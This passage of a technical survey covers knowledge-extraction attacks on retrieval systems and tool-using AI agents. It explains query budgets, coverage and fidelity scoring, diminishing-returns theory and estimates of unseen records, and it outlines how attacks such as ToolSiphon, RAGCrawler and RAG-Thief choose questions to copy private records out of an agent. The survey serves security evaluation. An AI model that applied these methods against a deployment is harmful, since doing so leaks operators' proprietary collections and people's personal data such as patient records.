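# Query budgets and how much private knowledge can be extracted from AI agents with retrieval or database tools

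## The setting and how recovered knowledge is scored

An AI agent is a program in which a language model answers requests by calling outside tools, such as a search index, a customer database or a folder of uploaded documents. Many organisations give these agents access to private material, and each answer reveals a little of it to whoever asked. Knowledge extraction is the attempt to rebuild the private material from the answers. How much an attacker can recover depends heavily on how many questions they can ask, so researchers who test for this leakage give each attack a query budget (B), the maximum number of queries the attacker may send to the agent in the test.

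The private material behind a tool is its knowledge source. It contains N records, each a document, passage or database row. In most tests, researchers build their own agent, load it with a sample of a public dataset in place of real private data, and attack it. The samples are small, with 200 records in some studies and 1,000 in others. Studies also measure success differently, so a figure such as "70% recovered" is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

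### From a question to an answer

Many of this report's figures on agents come from ToolSiphon, the test attack in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also gives an example in which a user asks an agent for earlier cases about a company's tax dispute. The agent has one tool that searches court cases and another that searches statutes. The model is given each tool's name, a short description of what it does, and the parameters it accepts. It compares the request with the descriptions, picks the case search, and writes the arguments, which are a short search phrase and a limit of five cases. The tool searches its own source and returns five records to the model. The model can then stop or make another call, and in this example it also queries the statute search before writing its answer.

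The limit of five is the retrieval depth (k), the number of records the system fetches per query. Depth can be one of the arguments the model writes, so it may change from call to call. Zang and colleagues report no single k for their tests.

The user sees only the final answer, which may draw on both tools. It may compress five records into two sentences or leave some of them out. Detail can also be lost earlier, when the model chooses the tool and writes the arguments.

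Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler system in which the model doesn't choose a tool. The user's question goes to the search, either directly or after an automatic rewrite. The search returns k records, and the model answers from them. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) both test this kind of system. Extraction should be somewhat easier here than from an agent with the same records, because there is no risk that the model picks the wrong tool.

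### Three kinds of tool

How a tool matches a request to its records determines what a query can return. Zang and colleagues tested three matching methods, each on two public datasets from which they drew 200 records at random. Every agent had ten tools (the target, two with related purposes and seven with unrelated ones), so the model could choose the wrong one.

Semantic document retrieval matches by meaning. An embedding model turns each record into a vector, a long list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same to the request, and the tool returns the k nearest records:

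$$D_k(q) = \operatorname{top-}k_{\,d \in D}\ \mathrm{sim}(q, d)$$

Here q is the request, D is the knowledge source, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Unless the operator sets a minimum similarity, the tool returns k records for any request, however poor the match. Zang and colleagues used this kind of tool for medical consultations and sentences about finance.

Database lookup searches rows with named fields. The tools in these tests used fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences between strings, so a misspelled product name still finds its row. A vague request does badly because it may contain no value that resembles anything in the fields. The two sources were marketing emails and entries on Pokémon characters.

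Keyword search, tested on Chinese statutes and on documents used to study gender bias in search results, ranks records by the words they share with the query. It uses BM25, a long-standing formula in search engines, which adds up a weight for each query word that a document contains. Rare words weigh more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also adjusts for length so that long documents don't rank higher just because they contain more words. A document that shares no words with the query scores zero, even if it answers the question in other terms.

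### What the attacker knows and may do

Zang et al. and Yao et al. both assume a black-box attacker, who can send questions and read final answers but cannot see anything inside the system, including the operator's standing instructions to the model, the model's choice of tool, the arguments it passes, the records the tool returns and their similarity scores. The attacker also cannot change the tools or add documents to the source.

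The attacker knows roughly what the tool is for, since product pages and help texts usually describe it. Zang and colleagues consider two cases. In the easier one, the attacker also has short descriptions of the agent's other tools. In the harder one, the attacker knows only the target tool's purpose and has to guess what other tools the agent has.

An attacker may not need even rough knowledge of a collection's topic, so an operator gains little by keeping the topic secret. Yao and colleagues normally gave their attack a phrase naming the topic. They then removed the phrase and let the attack use one query of its budget to ask a harmless question about the system's field. Its guesses at the topic were poor. For example, it identified a collection of COVID-19 papers as medical research on impact factors. But with N = 1,000, k = 10 and B = 1,000, the share of records exposed changed by only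 a few points on each of four collections. The largest fall was from 49.4% to 42.6%, and on one collection the share rose from 79.7% to 82.5%.

The attacker also has only an ordinary user's access, so extraction concerns the records that the user's account is permitted to see. Zang and colleagues tested this limit by dividing each 200-record source into three membership tiers and having the tool's backend filter records by account before every search. With B = 200, their attack recovered an average of 68.6% of the records in the permitted tiers and nothing above the account's tier in any of the nine combinations they tried.

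Many knowledge tools may control access only to the tool as a whole. Zang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 4,626 such tools and found that 2,600 (56.2%) described no finer control. They also inspected the code of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and found no finer control in 560 (76.2%). Both figures could overstate how many tools lack finer controls, because documentation can omit a control that a particular deployment enforces, and a plugin may call a service that does its own filtering.

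Within these limits the attacker may send B queries. Yao and colleagues use this budget to account for the fees a service charges per request and the attacker's wish to avoid attention. Studies set quite different budgets.

### Why operators care

One worry is that a competitor with a good copy of a private collection could offer much the same service without paying to assemble and maintain it. Zang and colleagues give the examples of clinical guidelines behind a medical assistant and in-house research reports behind a stock-analysis agent. Yao and colleagues tested this by building substitute assistants from the stolen text alone and asking them between 1,860 and 2,181 questions per collection, again with N = 1,000, k = 10 and B = 1,000. The best substitute answered 52.6% of the questions and declined the rest. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.699 to those of the original, on a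 scale where 1 means identical meaning. That is a poor replacement for the original service, though whoever built it paid nothing for the collection.

The other worry is that an attack will expose personal data. The test collections in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues include medical questions from patients and the internal email of the energy company Enron. Leaking a single record with a patient's details is a breach, even if the rest of the collection stays private. Most of the scores below measure the share of a collection that an attack recovers, so they suit the worry about copying much better than the worry about personal data.

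### Counting what the tool fetched

Coverage is the share of distinct records exposed or recovered so far. Yao and colleagues count it at retrieval. If $D_k(q_t)$ is the set of records that the search fetched for query number t, coverage after B queries is

$$C_{\text{ret}}(B) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B} D_k(q_t)\right|}{N}$$

The union sign means that a record counts once, however often the search returns it. If the system refuses to answer, the query counts as having fetched nothing. For example, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, an older attack that openly asks for copied text had zero coverage on all four collections (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000) because the model refused its requests. The search may well have fetched records for those requests, and they would have counted without the refusal rule.

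Only an evaluator can compute this score, because it requires a log of what the search returned, which a black-box attacker never sees. The score can also overstate what the attacker obtains, because a record counts in full as soon as it reaches the model, even if the answer uses only one clause of it or none.

### Judging the recovered text

Fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original records, in wording or in meaning. For wording, the usual measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If the shared sequence has L words, the original m words and the copy n words, then

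$$\text{ROUGE-L}_{F_1} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose a record reads "take the tablet twice a day with food" and the recovered text reads "take the tablet with food each morning". They share the five-word sequence "take the tablet with food", so the score is 10/15, or 0.67, even though the recovered dose is wrong.

Semantic similarity compares the meaning of two texts. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the score is usually the cosine between the vectors. This gives credit for paraphrase, which ROUGE-L mostly misses, but it is no better than ROUGE-L at catching a wrong dose, because two sentences about taking a tablet with food will have similar vectors whatever the dose.

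Both measures compare one pair of texts, and a study then has to average over many pairs. The choice of what to average over changes the meaning of the result. Zang and colleagues average over the M records that the attack produced, pairing each with whichever source record it resembles most:

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_{i}\ s(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $r_i$ is a source record, $\hat r_j$ a recovered one, and s either ROUGE-L or semantic similarity. An attack that recovers a single record perfectly and then stops scores 100%.

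Yao and colleagues compute semantic fidelity by matching each of the N source records to the closest piece of text in any answer and averaging the similarities. Omissions now lower the score, but an omitted record does not score zero, because texts from one field resemble each other and the record is still fairly close to something in the answers. On the COVID-19 papers, with Command-R as the answering model (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000), the weakest attack exposed 15.4% of the records and had a semantic fidelity of 0.444. Even if those 154 records had come out perfectly, the other 846 must have contributed an average of at least 0.34 each. RAGCrawler, the attack that Yao and colleagues propose, exposed 54.4% of the same collection and scored 0.614. Coverage more than tripled while fidelity rose by 0.17, so small differences in fidelity can correspond to large differences in how many records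 the attacker has exposed.

### Counting what the answers gave away

Coverage can also be measured from the agent's answers. This is closer to what an attacker ends up with, but much harder, because answers are prose and someone has to decide which records they contain. Zang and colleagues use language models for most of this work. One model splits each answer into candidate records, with instructions to add nothing. When two candidates have a semantic similarity above 0.9, the model decides whether they describe the same record, and duplicates are removed.

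The remaining candidates then go through a comparison with the source. Each pair of a source record and a recovered record gets a quality score, the geometric mean of its two fidelity measures:

$$p_{ij} = \sqrt{a_{ij}\, b_{ij}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the ROUGE-L score between source record i and recovered record j, and $b_{ij}$ is their semantic similarity. A program finds the one-to-one pairing of source and recovered records with the highest total quality and discards pairs below a threshold. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then checks whether the two texts in each remaining pair are the same underlying record and whether the copy keeps the core information. Coverage is the number of pairs that pass both checks, divided by N. Because the pairing is one-to-one, recovering the same record more than once does not increase coverage.

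Zang and colleagues had people check the automatic judgements. Three experts labelled 400 pairs, half of which the procedure had accepted. Judged against their labels, the procedure identified 98.3% of the true recoveries and wrongly accepted 2.4% of the failures. In a separate audit, five reviewers checked samples from the earlier steps. They agreed with between 93% and 100% of the model's extractions, depending on the dataset and the attack, and found every sampled decision about duplicates correct.

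In a single run, coverage measured from the answers should be no higher than coverage measured at retrieval, since the model cannot pass on a record it never received. Yao and colleagues do not report the gap between the two, but one of their results hints at how wide it can be. The test used a collection of computer science papers, with Llama-3-8B as the answering model (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000). An attack called IKEA, which asks ordinary-sounding questions built around keywords, reached 51.3% coverage at retrieval, and RAGCrawler reached 66.1%. The semantic fidelity of the extracted material was almost the same, at 0.495 for IKEA and 0.523 for RAGCrawler. Yet the substitute assistant built from IKEA's material answered 1.8% of the test questions without declining, compared with 38.1% for the one built from RAGCrawler's. Yao and colleagues attribute this to IKEA having stayed in one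 region of the collection. It may also be that much of the text retrieved for IKEA never reached the answers, and we cannot tell from coverage at retrieval how much each explanation contributes.

### One score for the whole copy

Coverage ignores padding in the copy, and the fidelity average used by Zang and colleagues ignores gaps in it. They therefore add a knowledge-source reconstruction score (KSR). It takes the same best one-to-one pairing, adds up the pair qualities to a total $P$, without the threshold or the model's verdict, and divides by the combined size of source and copy:

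$$\text{KSR} = \frac{2P}{N+M}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of P/N, the quality-weighted share of the source that the attacker recovered, and P/M, the quality-weighted share of the copy that is sound.

If a source holds 200 records and an attack returns 150, each a copy of a different record with pair quality 0.9, then P = 135 and the score is 270/350, or 0.77. If the attack also returns 50 duplicates that remained after the earlier clean-up, M rises to 200, P stays at 135, and the score falls to 270/400, or 0.68. Coverage is 75% in both cases. Invented records and records from the wrong tool lower the score in nearly the same way, because they add to M but add little or nothing to P.

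The score can also exceed coverage. If the 150 copies were perfect and there were no duplicates, the score would be 300/350, or 0.86, while coverage would be 0.75. On the medical source, the full ToolSiphon attack has 82% coverage and a reconstruction score of 84% (N = 200, B = 200), but the 84% is not a share of records.

Two cut-down versions of the attack, run on the same source with the same N and B, show why a combined score is useful. One kept only the part that steers questions towards the right tool, and it recovered 28% of the records with an average ROUGE-L of 81% on the recovered text. The other kept only the part that builds new questions from earlier answers, and it recovered 63% of the records with an average ROUGE-L of 31%. Coverage and fidelity therefore rank the two versions in opposite orders. The reconstruction score, which combines them, was 35% for the first and 46% for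 the second.

### Counting the queries

Every score so far describes the state of things at the end of a fixed budget. Queries to target turns the question around and asks how many queries an attack needs to reach a stated coverage, written $\gamma$:

$$Q_\gamma = \min\{\,t : C(t) \ge \gamma\,\}$$

$Q_{0.7}$ is the number of queries an attack needs to reach 70% coverage. Coverage never falls as queries accumulate, so it stays at or above 70% from then on.

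Yao and colleagues let each attack run for up to 5,000 queries and write "> 5,000" for those that had not reached the target coverage by then. Such a value is right-censored, meaning that the attack would need more than 5,000 queries or would never reach the target. On the COVID-19 papers (N = 1,000, k = 10), RAGCrawler needed 4,040 queries to reach 70%. IKEA had reached only 19.6% at the cap, and the coverage listed beside its censored entry shows how far it was from the target.

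Yao and colleagues report that RAGCrawler cuts the queries needed for 70% coverage by a factor of at least 4.03 on average. This is the mean of its ratios against the best rival on each of four collections: 1.24, 4.30, 8.40 and 2.17. Only the 2.17 compares two observed counts. No rival reached 70% coverage on the other three collections, so those ratios divide the query cap by RAGCrawler's count and are lower bounds. The average therefore depends partly on the cap. If the cap had been 10,000 queries and the rivals had still fallen short, the average would have been about 7.5.

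### Retrieval efficiency and its link to coverage

Retrieval efficiency is the number of distinct target records retrieved, divided by all records retrieved, repeats included. Qi and colleagues use it as the retrieval score in their benchmark:

$$E = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B} R_t \cap D^*\right|}{\sum_{t=1}^{B} |R_t|}$$

$R_t$ is the set of records fetched for query $t$, and $D^*$ is the set the attacker wants, which is the whole source unless the attack targets part of it. An efficiency of 1 means that no query fetched a record that an earlier query had fetched.

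The benchmark pairs its retrieval score with a separate score for how much of the fetched text the model's answers reproduced, and with a combined score that counts a record only if the search fetched it and the answer repeated it closely enough. Separate scores help in interpreting the IKEA attack, which had a retrieval efficiency of 15.83% on a set of Chinese medical dialogues but an answer score of only 0.23% by ROUGE-L. The search fetched records, but the answers reproduced almost none of their wording. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. IKEA's answers blend all the retrieved records into one paragraph. The benchmark compares that paragraph with the records joined end to end, then divides by the number of records, k, so even a perfect answer could score no more than 1/k. The measured score is so low that the conclusion probably stands, but IKEA's answer scores are not directly comparable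 with those of attacks that obtain record-by-record copies.

Efficiency and coverage at retrieval have the same numerator when the attacker wants the whole source. If every query fetches exactly k records, the total fetched is kB, and one score converts into the other:

$$C_{\text{ret}} = E \cdot \frac{kB}{N}$$

With N = 1,000, k = 10 and B = 200, the queries fill 2,000 slots. If efficiency is 0.4, 800 of those slots hold a record not seen before, so coverage is 800 out of 1,000 records, or 80%.

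An efficiency of 0.4 sounds mediocre, but the highest possible value here is 0.5. There are 2,000 slots and only 1,000 different records to put in them, so at least half of the slots must hold repeats, however clever the questions. In general

$$E_{\max} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{N}{kB}\right)$$

The ceiling stays at 1 until the attack has fetched as many records as the source contains, then halves each time the budget doubles. The table follows one hypothetical attack on the same 1,000 records at k = 10.

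| Queries sent | Records fetched, with repeats | Distinct records | Retrieval efficiency | Highest possible efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 920 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 92% |

Efficiency drops from 0.80 to 0.23 while the share of the collection the attacker has recovered rises from less than half to nearly all. An evaluator who saw only the efficiency column might think the attack was failing.

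Efficiency also falls in real runs, even when the attack succeeds. On a collection of consumer-health documents (N = 1,000, k = 10), RAGCrawler reached 50% coverage after 200 queries and 90% after 1,753. If every query filled its ten slots, efficiency fell from 0.25 to 0.05 between those two points. The maximum possible efficiency fell from 0.50 to 0.057, so by the end the attack was close to the maximum.

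Efficiency therefore cannot be compared across budgets, collection sizes or retrieval depths, all of which affect the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling does not solve this, because once the slots outnumber the records, the result is simply coverage. At a fixed N, k and B, efficiency is still a sound way to rank attacks by how often they retrieve the same records, which is how Qi and colleagues use it. However, they do not report the retrieval depth for their own runs, so their efficiencies cannot be converted to coverage. For agents, the conversion also requires tool logs. A question may trigger several tool calls or none, so the evaluator has to replace kB with the logged number of records that the target tool returned.

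## Why each further query recovers less

As an extraction attack recovers more records, each new query is more likely to return some it already has. These repeats fill retrieval slots without adding anything, so the attack slows down. A simple model that leaves out all other difficulties shows how strong this effect is.

### If queries drew records at random

Suppose each query fetches k different records, picked at random from the N in the knowledge source. Any particular record has a chance of k/N of coming up in one query and a chance of 1 − k/N of staying hidden. Staying hidden through B independent queries has probability (1 − k/N) multiplied by itself B times, so expected coverage is

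$$\mathbb{E}[C(B)] = 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}$$

With N = 1,000 records and k = 10 records returned per query, random draws recover 63% of the records after 100 queries and 87% after 200. No attack can recover everything in fewer than N/k queries, which is 100 here, and reaching that minimum requires every query to return ten records that no other query returns. In 100 queries, random draws also return 1,000 records, but 366 of them are repeats.

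The marginal gain is the number of new records that one further query adds. In this model, query number t adds k(1 − k/N)^(t−1) records on average, which is 10 for the first query, 3.7 for the 101st and 1.3 for the 201st. Each query uncovers 1% of whatever is still hidden, so halving the hidden part always takes about 69 queries, whether 1,000 records remain or 100. The number of queries to a target coverage γ is therefore roughly

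$$Q_\gamma \approx \frac{N}{k}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The exact formula gives 120 queries for 70% coverage, 230 for 90% and 459 for 99%, so going from 90% to 99% takes about as many queries as reaching 90%.

Collection size and retrieval depth matter here only through their ratio. Fetching 10 records per query from 1,000 produces the same curve as fetching 100 from 10,000. At k = 10, a collection of 100,000 records needs 100 times as many queries as one of 1,000 for the same coverage. A result from a small test collection therefore does not carry over to a large one at the same k and B. A fairer comparison holds kB/N constant, the number of times the budget could fetch the whole collection if nothing repeated.

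### When some records are easier to reach

Real searches don't give every record an equal chance. Some records match many questions and others match few. If a typical query fetches record i with probability $p_i$, and the queries are still independent, expected coverage becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[C(B)] = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^{B}$$

The records' retrieval probabilities add up to k, so one record can only become more likely to be retrieved if others become less likely. Random drawing covers the most records when all have equal chances, because slots that go to popular records soon return mostly repeats.

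If half of the same 1,000 records receive 90% of the retrieval slots at k = 10, each of these easy records has a 1.8% chance of coming up in a query, and each of the remaining hard records has a 0.2% chance. After 200 queries, the attacker has found 97% of the easy half and 33% of the hard half, or 65% overall. Reaching 93% takes 1,000 queries.

Some records may never appear in the results, because they don't rank in the top k for any question an ordinary user would write. The last column of the table assumes that 200 of the 500 hard records are unreachable for this reason and that the other 300 share the remaining tenth of the slots.

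| Queries | Equal chances | Half the records take 90% of slots | The same, with 200 records unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 51% | 50% |
| 200 | 87% | 65% | 63% |
| 400 | 98% | 78% | 72% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 79% |

The last column can never pass 80%, but at 200 queries it is only two points below the column beside it. A test that stops at 200 queries therefore cannot show whether the remaining records are slow to appear or can never be retrieved.

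Measured curves can flatten even more than the uneven model's curve. On the consumer-health documents, RAGCrawler needed 200 queries to reach 50% coverage and 1,753 to reach 90%. The corresponding figures are 69 and 230 under equal chances, and about 100 and 800 in the uneven model. All three cases use N = 1,000 and k = 10.

In semantic retrieval, a record can be hard to reach because another record lies closer to almost every question. Black and So (2026), in *Learning Nearest-Neighbor Maps from Adaptive Queries*, studied how many queries it takes to recover all n hidden points exactly when each query returns only the nearest point, as in semantic retrieval with k = 1. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to n times the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The kissing number is 6 in two dimensions,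 12 in three and 196,560 in 24.

In one of their constructions, one hidden point lies at the centre of a sphere and a second lies at one of many well-separated positions on the surface. The search returns the central point for every query except one placed exactly on the second point. In 24 dimensions there are 196,560 possible positions, and an attacker would have to try about half of them on average to find the second point.

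Embedding models usually have hundreds of dimensions, and at that size the bound far exceeds any query budget. But it applies to recovering every point in the worst possible arrangement. An attacker who would settle for 80% of the points needs far fewer queries, and a search that returns ten records instead of one would expose both points in the construction. The result is more useful for explaining how a broadly worded record can keep a specialised neighbour out of the answers.

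### The best next query

An attacker can do better than random draws by aiming questions at parts of the collection that earlier answers have not touched. Yao and colleagues work out how much well-chosen questions can help by treating extraction as an adaptive stochastic coverage problem. The attacker asks questions one at a time, each question uncovers a partly random set of records, and the aim is to uncover as many different records as possible within a budget. The randomness comes from steps inside the system, such as an automatic rewrite of the question before the search.

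Let S be the set of questions sent so far, f(S) the number of distinct records they fetched, and ψ the history of which question fetched what. The expected marginal gain of a new question q is

$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,f(S\cup\{q\}) - f(S)\ \big|\ \psi\,\big]$$

A query q that would fetch ten records has a gain of seven new records if three of the ten have already come up, but only two if eight have come up by the time the attacker sends it.

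Yao and colleagues prove that this gain never rises as the attack goes on. Let R be the set of records revealed at some moment, and R′ the larger set revealed at a later one. Let Y be the set that q would fetch. The gain of q is the number of records in Y that are not yet revealed, and taking a larger set away from Y cannot leave more behind:

$$|Y\setminus R| \;\ge\; |Y\setminus R'|$$

This is true whatever Y turns out to be. The system also handles each question separately, so every possible Y is as likely at the later moment as at the earlier one. Averaging both sides over Y gives

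$$\Delta(q\mid\psi) = \mathbb{E}\,|Y\setminus R| \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,|Y\setminus R'| = \Delta(q\mid\psi')$$

where ψ′ is the longer history.

The result applies to a fixed question that the attacker has not yet sent. In a real attack, a query can still add more records than the one before it. An attacker who sends 50 queries on one topic and then switches to another may start recovering more new records per query, because the questions about the second topic would have recovered more all along.

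Golovin and Krause (2010) named this property of diminishing returns in *Adaptive Submodularity*. Their results imply that a greedy attack, which always sends the question with the highest expected gain, has an expected coverage of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy would achieve with the same number of queries.

A rough argument shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose the best strategy would expose 800 records with B queries, and the greedy attack has exposed none yet. At least one of those B queries must expose at least 800/B records on its own, and the greedy choice exposes at least as many. The same argument applies to the gap left after each step, so every greedy query closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap. After B queries, at most 1/e of the original gap, about 37%, is left. The random-draw model gave 63% after 100 queries for the same reason, since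 each query uncovered a hundredth of the records still hidden.

The theorem also covers unequal budgets. A greedy attack with L queries achieves at least $1-e^{-L/B}$ of what the best strategy achieves with B, which is 86% with twice as many queries and 95% with three times as many. Golovin and Krause also cite an earlier proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

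### What the guarantee leaves out

The 63% is a share of the best attainable coverage, which may itself be low. If the budget or unreachable records limit every strategy to 40% of the collection, the greedy attack is guaranteed to recover at least about 25% of it, though it may do much better.

A black-box attacker also cannot follow the greedy rule, because the rule requires knowing which records each question fetched. RAGCrawler instead extracts the people, things and relations mentioned in each answer, links them in a graph, and treats growth of the graph as a sign that the query reached new records. The guarantee therefore applies to RAGCrawler only to the extent that graph growth tracks the real gain in records reached.

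Golovin and Krause show that the guarantee weakens when the attacker chooses questions imperfectly. If the attacker always picks a question with at least half the best available gain, the guaranteed share falls from 63% to 39%. If each question can instead fall short of the best gain by up to ε records, the guarantee drops by ε records per query. With N = 1,000 and B = 1,000, an error of 0.64 records per query eliminates the guarantee, even if the best strategy could expose the whole collection. The real gain late in an attack is often smaller than that, so the guarantee is weak for long attacks that rely on estimated gains.

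The proof also requires a system without memory. An agent that remembers the conversation may decide it already has the relevant records and skip the search, and an operator may slow or block an account after many requests. In both cases earlier questions affect what a later question fetches, so the chances of each possible Y change. Golovin and Krause note that their theory doesn't directly address problems in which an action changes the underlying situation.

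The proof is also limited because it treats the collection as fixed and only the system's own randomness as uncertain. Its formula uses the expected gain that someone who knew the whole collection would calculate, but a real attacker learns the contents from the answers. One answer may mention a project name, making a question about that project the best one available when it had looked worthless before. Golovin and Krause describe an extreme version, in which several observations together encode the location of a treasure but no single one is worth much. Their guarantee does not cover such cases.

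Unlike an attacker, an evaluator who owns the test collection can write a large pool of plausible questions, run the search on each, and record exactly what it fetches. Golovin and Krause show that no selection of B questions from the pool can expose more records than an attack has already exposed plus the B largest remaining gains, where a question's gain is the number of new records it would expose. If an attack has exposed 600 of 1,000 records with 200 queries, and the 200 largest remaining gains add up to 150, the best selection could not have exposed more than 750, so the attack achieved at least 80% of what the pool allowed. The bound doesn't cover questions outside the pool, so the pool has to be varied.

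### Copying databases through a search form

Database researchers studied a similar problem well before AI agents existed. Many websites keep a database behind a search form that returns only the first k matches, and search engines wanted to copy the contents. In *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2012) studied how few queries are enough to retrieve every row. The minimum is again N/k, and they worked out how many more queries a crawler may need.

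Their method for numeric fields starts with a query that covers everything. If more than k rows match, the form returns k of them and signals that there are others. The crawler then splits the range, for example into cars below and above a certain price, using the rows it has seen to place the split, and repeats this until every slice holds k rows or fewer. With d numeric fields, the number of queries is at most proportional to dN/k. When the fields are categories such as make or body style, the worst case is much higher. For two or more such fields, where field i has $U_i$ possible values, the limit is

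$$\frac{N}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min\!\left\{U_i,\frac{N}{k}\right\}+\sum_{i=1}^{d}U_i$$

With N = 1,000, k = 10 and three fields of 100 values each, the total is 30,300 queries, compared with a minimum of 100. Sheng and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these limits by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

In practice, the crawler did much better, retrieving all 69,768 rows of a dataset from Yahoo! Autos, a car-sales site, in around 200 queries at k = 1,000, where the minimum was 70. Random draws would have found about 94% of the rows with the same budget, and would have needed roughly 800 queries to find them all. The crawler avoided this long tail because it could request non-overlapping slices through the form and see whether each was complete. An AI agent rarely allows either, because the model writes the search arguments and its answer seldom shows how many matching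 records it left out.

Sheng and colleagues also identify a case where full recovery is impossible. If more than k rows have identical values in every field, the server can return the same k each time and never show the others. Something similar could happen with an agent whose source contains large groups of near-identical records, such as templated emails.

Keyword search boxes are closer to the tools that agents use, since a crawler cannot use them to request exact slices of the data. Barbosa and Freire, in *Siphoning Hidden-Web Data through Keyword-Based Interfaces*, automatically generated small sets of representative keywords and reported coverage of more than 90% on most of the real websites they tested, though they called the results preliminary. Wang, Shea and colleagues, in *Progressive Deep Web Crawling Through Keyword Queries For Data Enrichment*, studied how to find as many of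 a user's listed records as possible in a hidden database with a fixed number of queries. They showed that picking the best set of queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

A small example from Wang and colleagues shows how a limit on results per query makes vague queries less useful. The hidden database lists nine restaurants, the search returns two results at a time, and the user wants details of four. The query "House" matches six restaurants, but the search returns only two of them, and just one is on the user's list. The queries "Thai" and "Noodle House" together find all four. However, the user can't know how useful a query will be until the results come back. Wang and colleagues therefore first draw a sample of the hidden database and use it to estimate the benefit of each query. With this and other improvements, their method covered up to seven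 times as many records as sending one query for each record on the list.

### Estimating what remains unseen

An evaluator or attacker doesn't need to know N to judge how much an attack still has to find. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the basic method during their wartime work on German ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as estimating the probability that, after n draws from an urn of coloured balls, the next ball has a colour not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by n.

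The same reasoning applies to retrieval. If any one of an attack's B queries had come last, its new records would have been those that no other query fetched. The average number of such records per query is $f_1/B$, where $f_1$ is the number of records that exactly one query fetched. This estimates the marginal gain, which is the number of new records the next query will fetch. Dividing it by k, the number of records each query returns, estimates the share of the next query's results that will be new.

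That share can be much smaller than the share of the collection still unseen. The table applies the estimates to the two earlier models after 200 queries, with N = 1,000 and k = 10. All values are averages.

| | Equal chances | Half the records take 90% of slots |
|---|---|---|
| Records fetched exactly once | 271 | 183 |
| Estimated new records from the next query | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| Estimated share of slots going to unseen records | 13.5% | 9.1% |
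| Chao estimate of unseen records | 135 | 145 |
| Records actually unseen | 134 | 348 |

In the uneven model, Good–Turing correctly predicts that 9% of the next query's slots will hold new records, yet 35% of the collection is still hidden. Hidden records are mostly the ones that queries rarely reach, so they take up a smaller share of the slots than of the collection. Chao's method estimates the number of unseen records directly, by squaring the number of records seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. The estimate is accurate when all records are equally likely to be retrieved, but it is less than half the true number when they are not, so evaluators should treat it as a lower limit.

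A third method, by Good and Toulmin, estimates how many new records a longer attack would find. If $f_i$ is the number of records that exactly i queries fetched, and the attack goes on for t times as many queries as it has already sent, the expected number of new records is roughly

$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

The powers of t grow quickly once t exceeds 1, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate can then become unstable. A log of 200 queries can support a forecast for 400 but not for 1,000.

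With 2,000 independent draws, the Good–Turing estimate should typically be off by less than two percentage points, since *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at just over 0.6/n. But the ten records that one question fetches are similar in meaning and tend to come up together, so 200 queries provide less information than 2,000 independent draws, and the real error is probably larger. The estimate is also least reliable in relative terms when little seems to be left. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator can be proportionally accurate for every possible distribution. If no record in the log has come up exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though there may still be records that the attack has almost no chance of reaching.

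The estimates also assume that the attacker keeps asking in the same way. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of automated discovery, points out that Good–Turing applies to the current way of generating samples. In IKEA's run on the COVID-19 papers (N = 1,000, k = 10), coverage rose from 16.1% after 1,000 queries to only 19.6% after 5,000, or about one new record for every 114 extra queries. Any estimate from that log would have put the remaining gain near zero, although RAGCrawler got past 70%. A low estimate is evidence that one attack will recover little more, and an evaluator needs logs from quite different attacks before concluding that little more can be extracted from the collection.

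An attacker could apply the same idea separately to each line of questioning. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) studies how to find as many new items as possible by making requests to several sources. After each request, its algorithm uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate which source is most likely to produce something new. For an attacker, the sources would be topics or styles of question. This comes close to the greedy rule without access to the system's logs, but the attacker has to recognise repeated records from the wording of the answers, which is harder when the model paraphrases.

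## How much has been recovered at different budgets

A few studies have measured how much extraction attacks recover as the query budget grows. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next query, which largely determines how soon they start retrieving records they already have.

### How each attack chooses its next question

RAG-Thief, published in 2024, builds each new query from a passage it has already recovered. A language model guesses the text before and after the passage, and RAG-Thief sends that guess along with an open request to copy out what the search returned. If a passage mentions something the collection doesn't cover, the next queries tend to be about that subject and return little new text.

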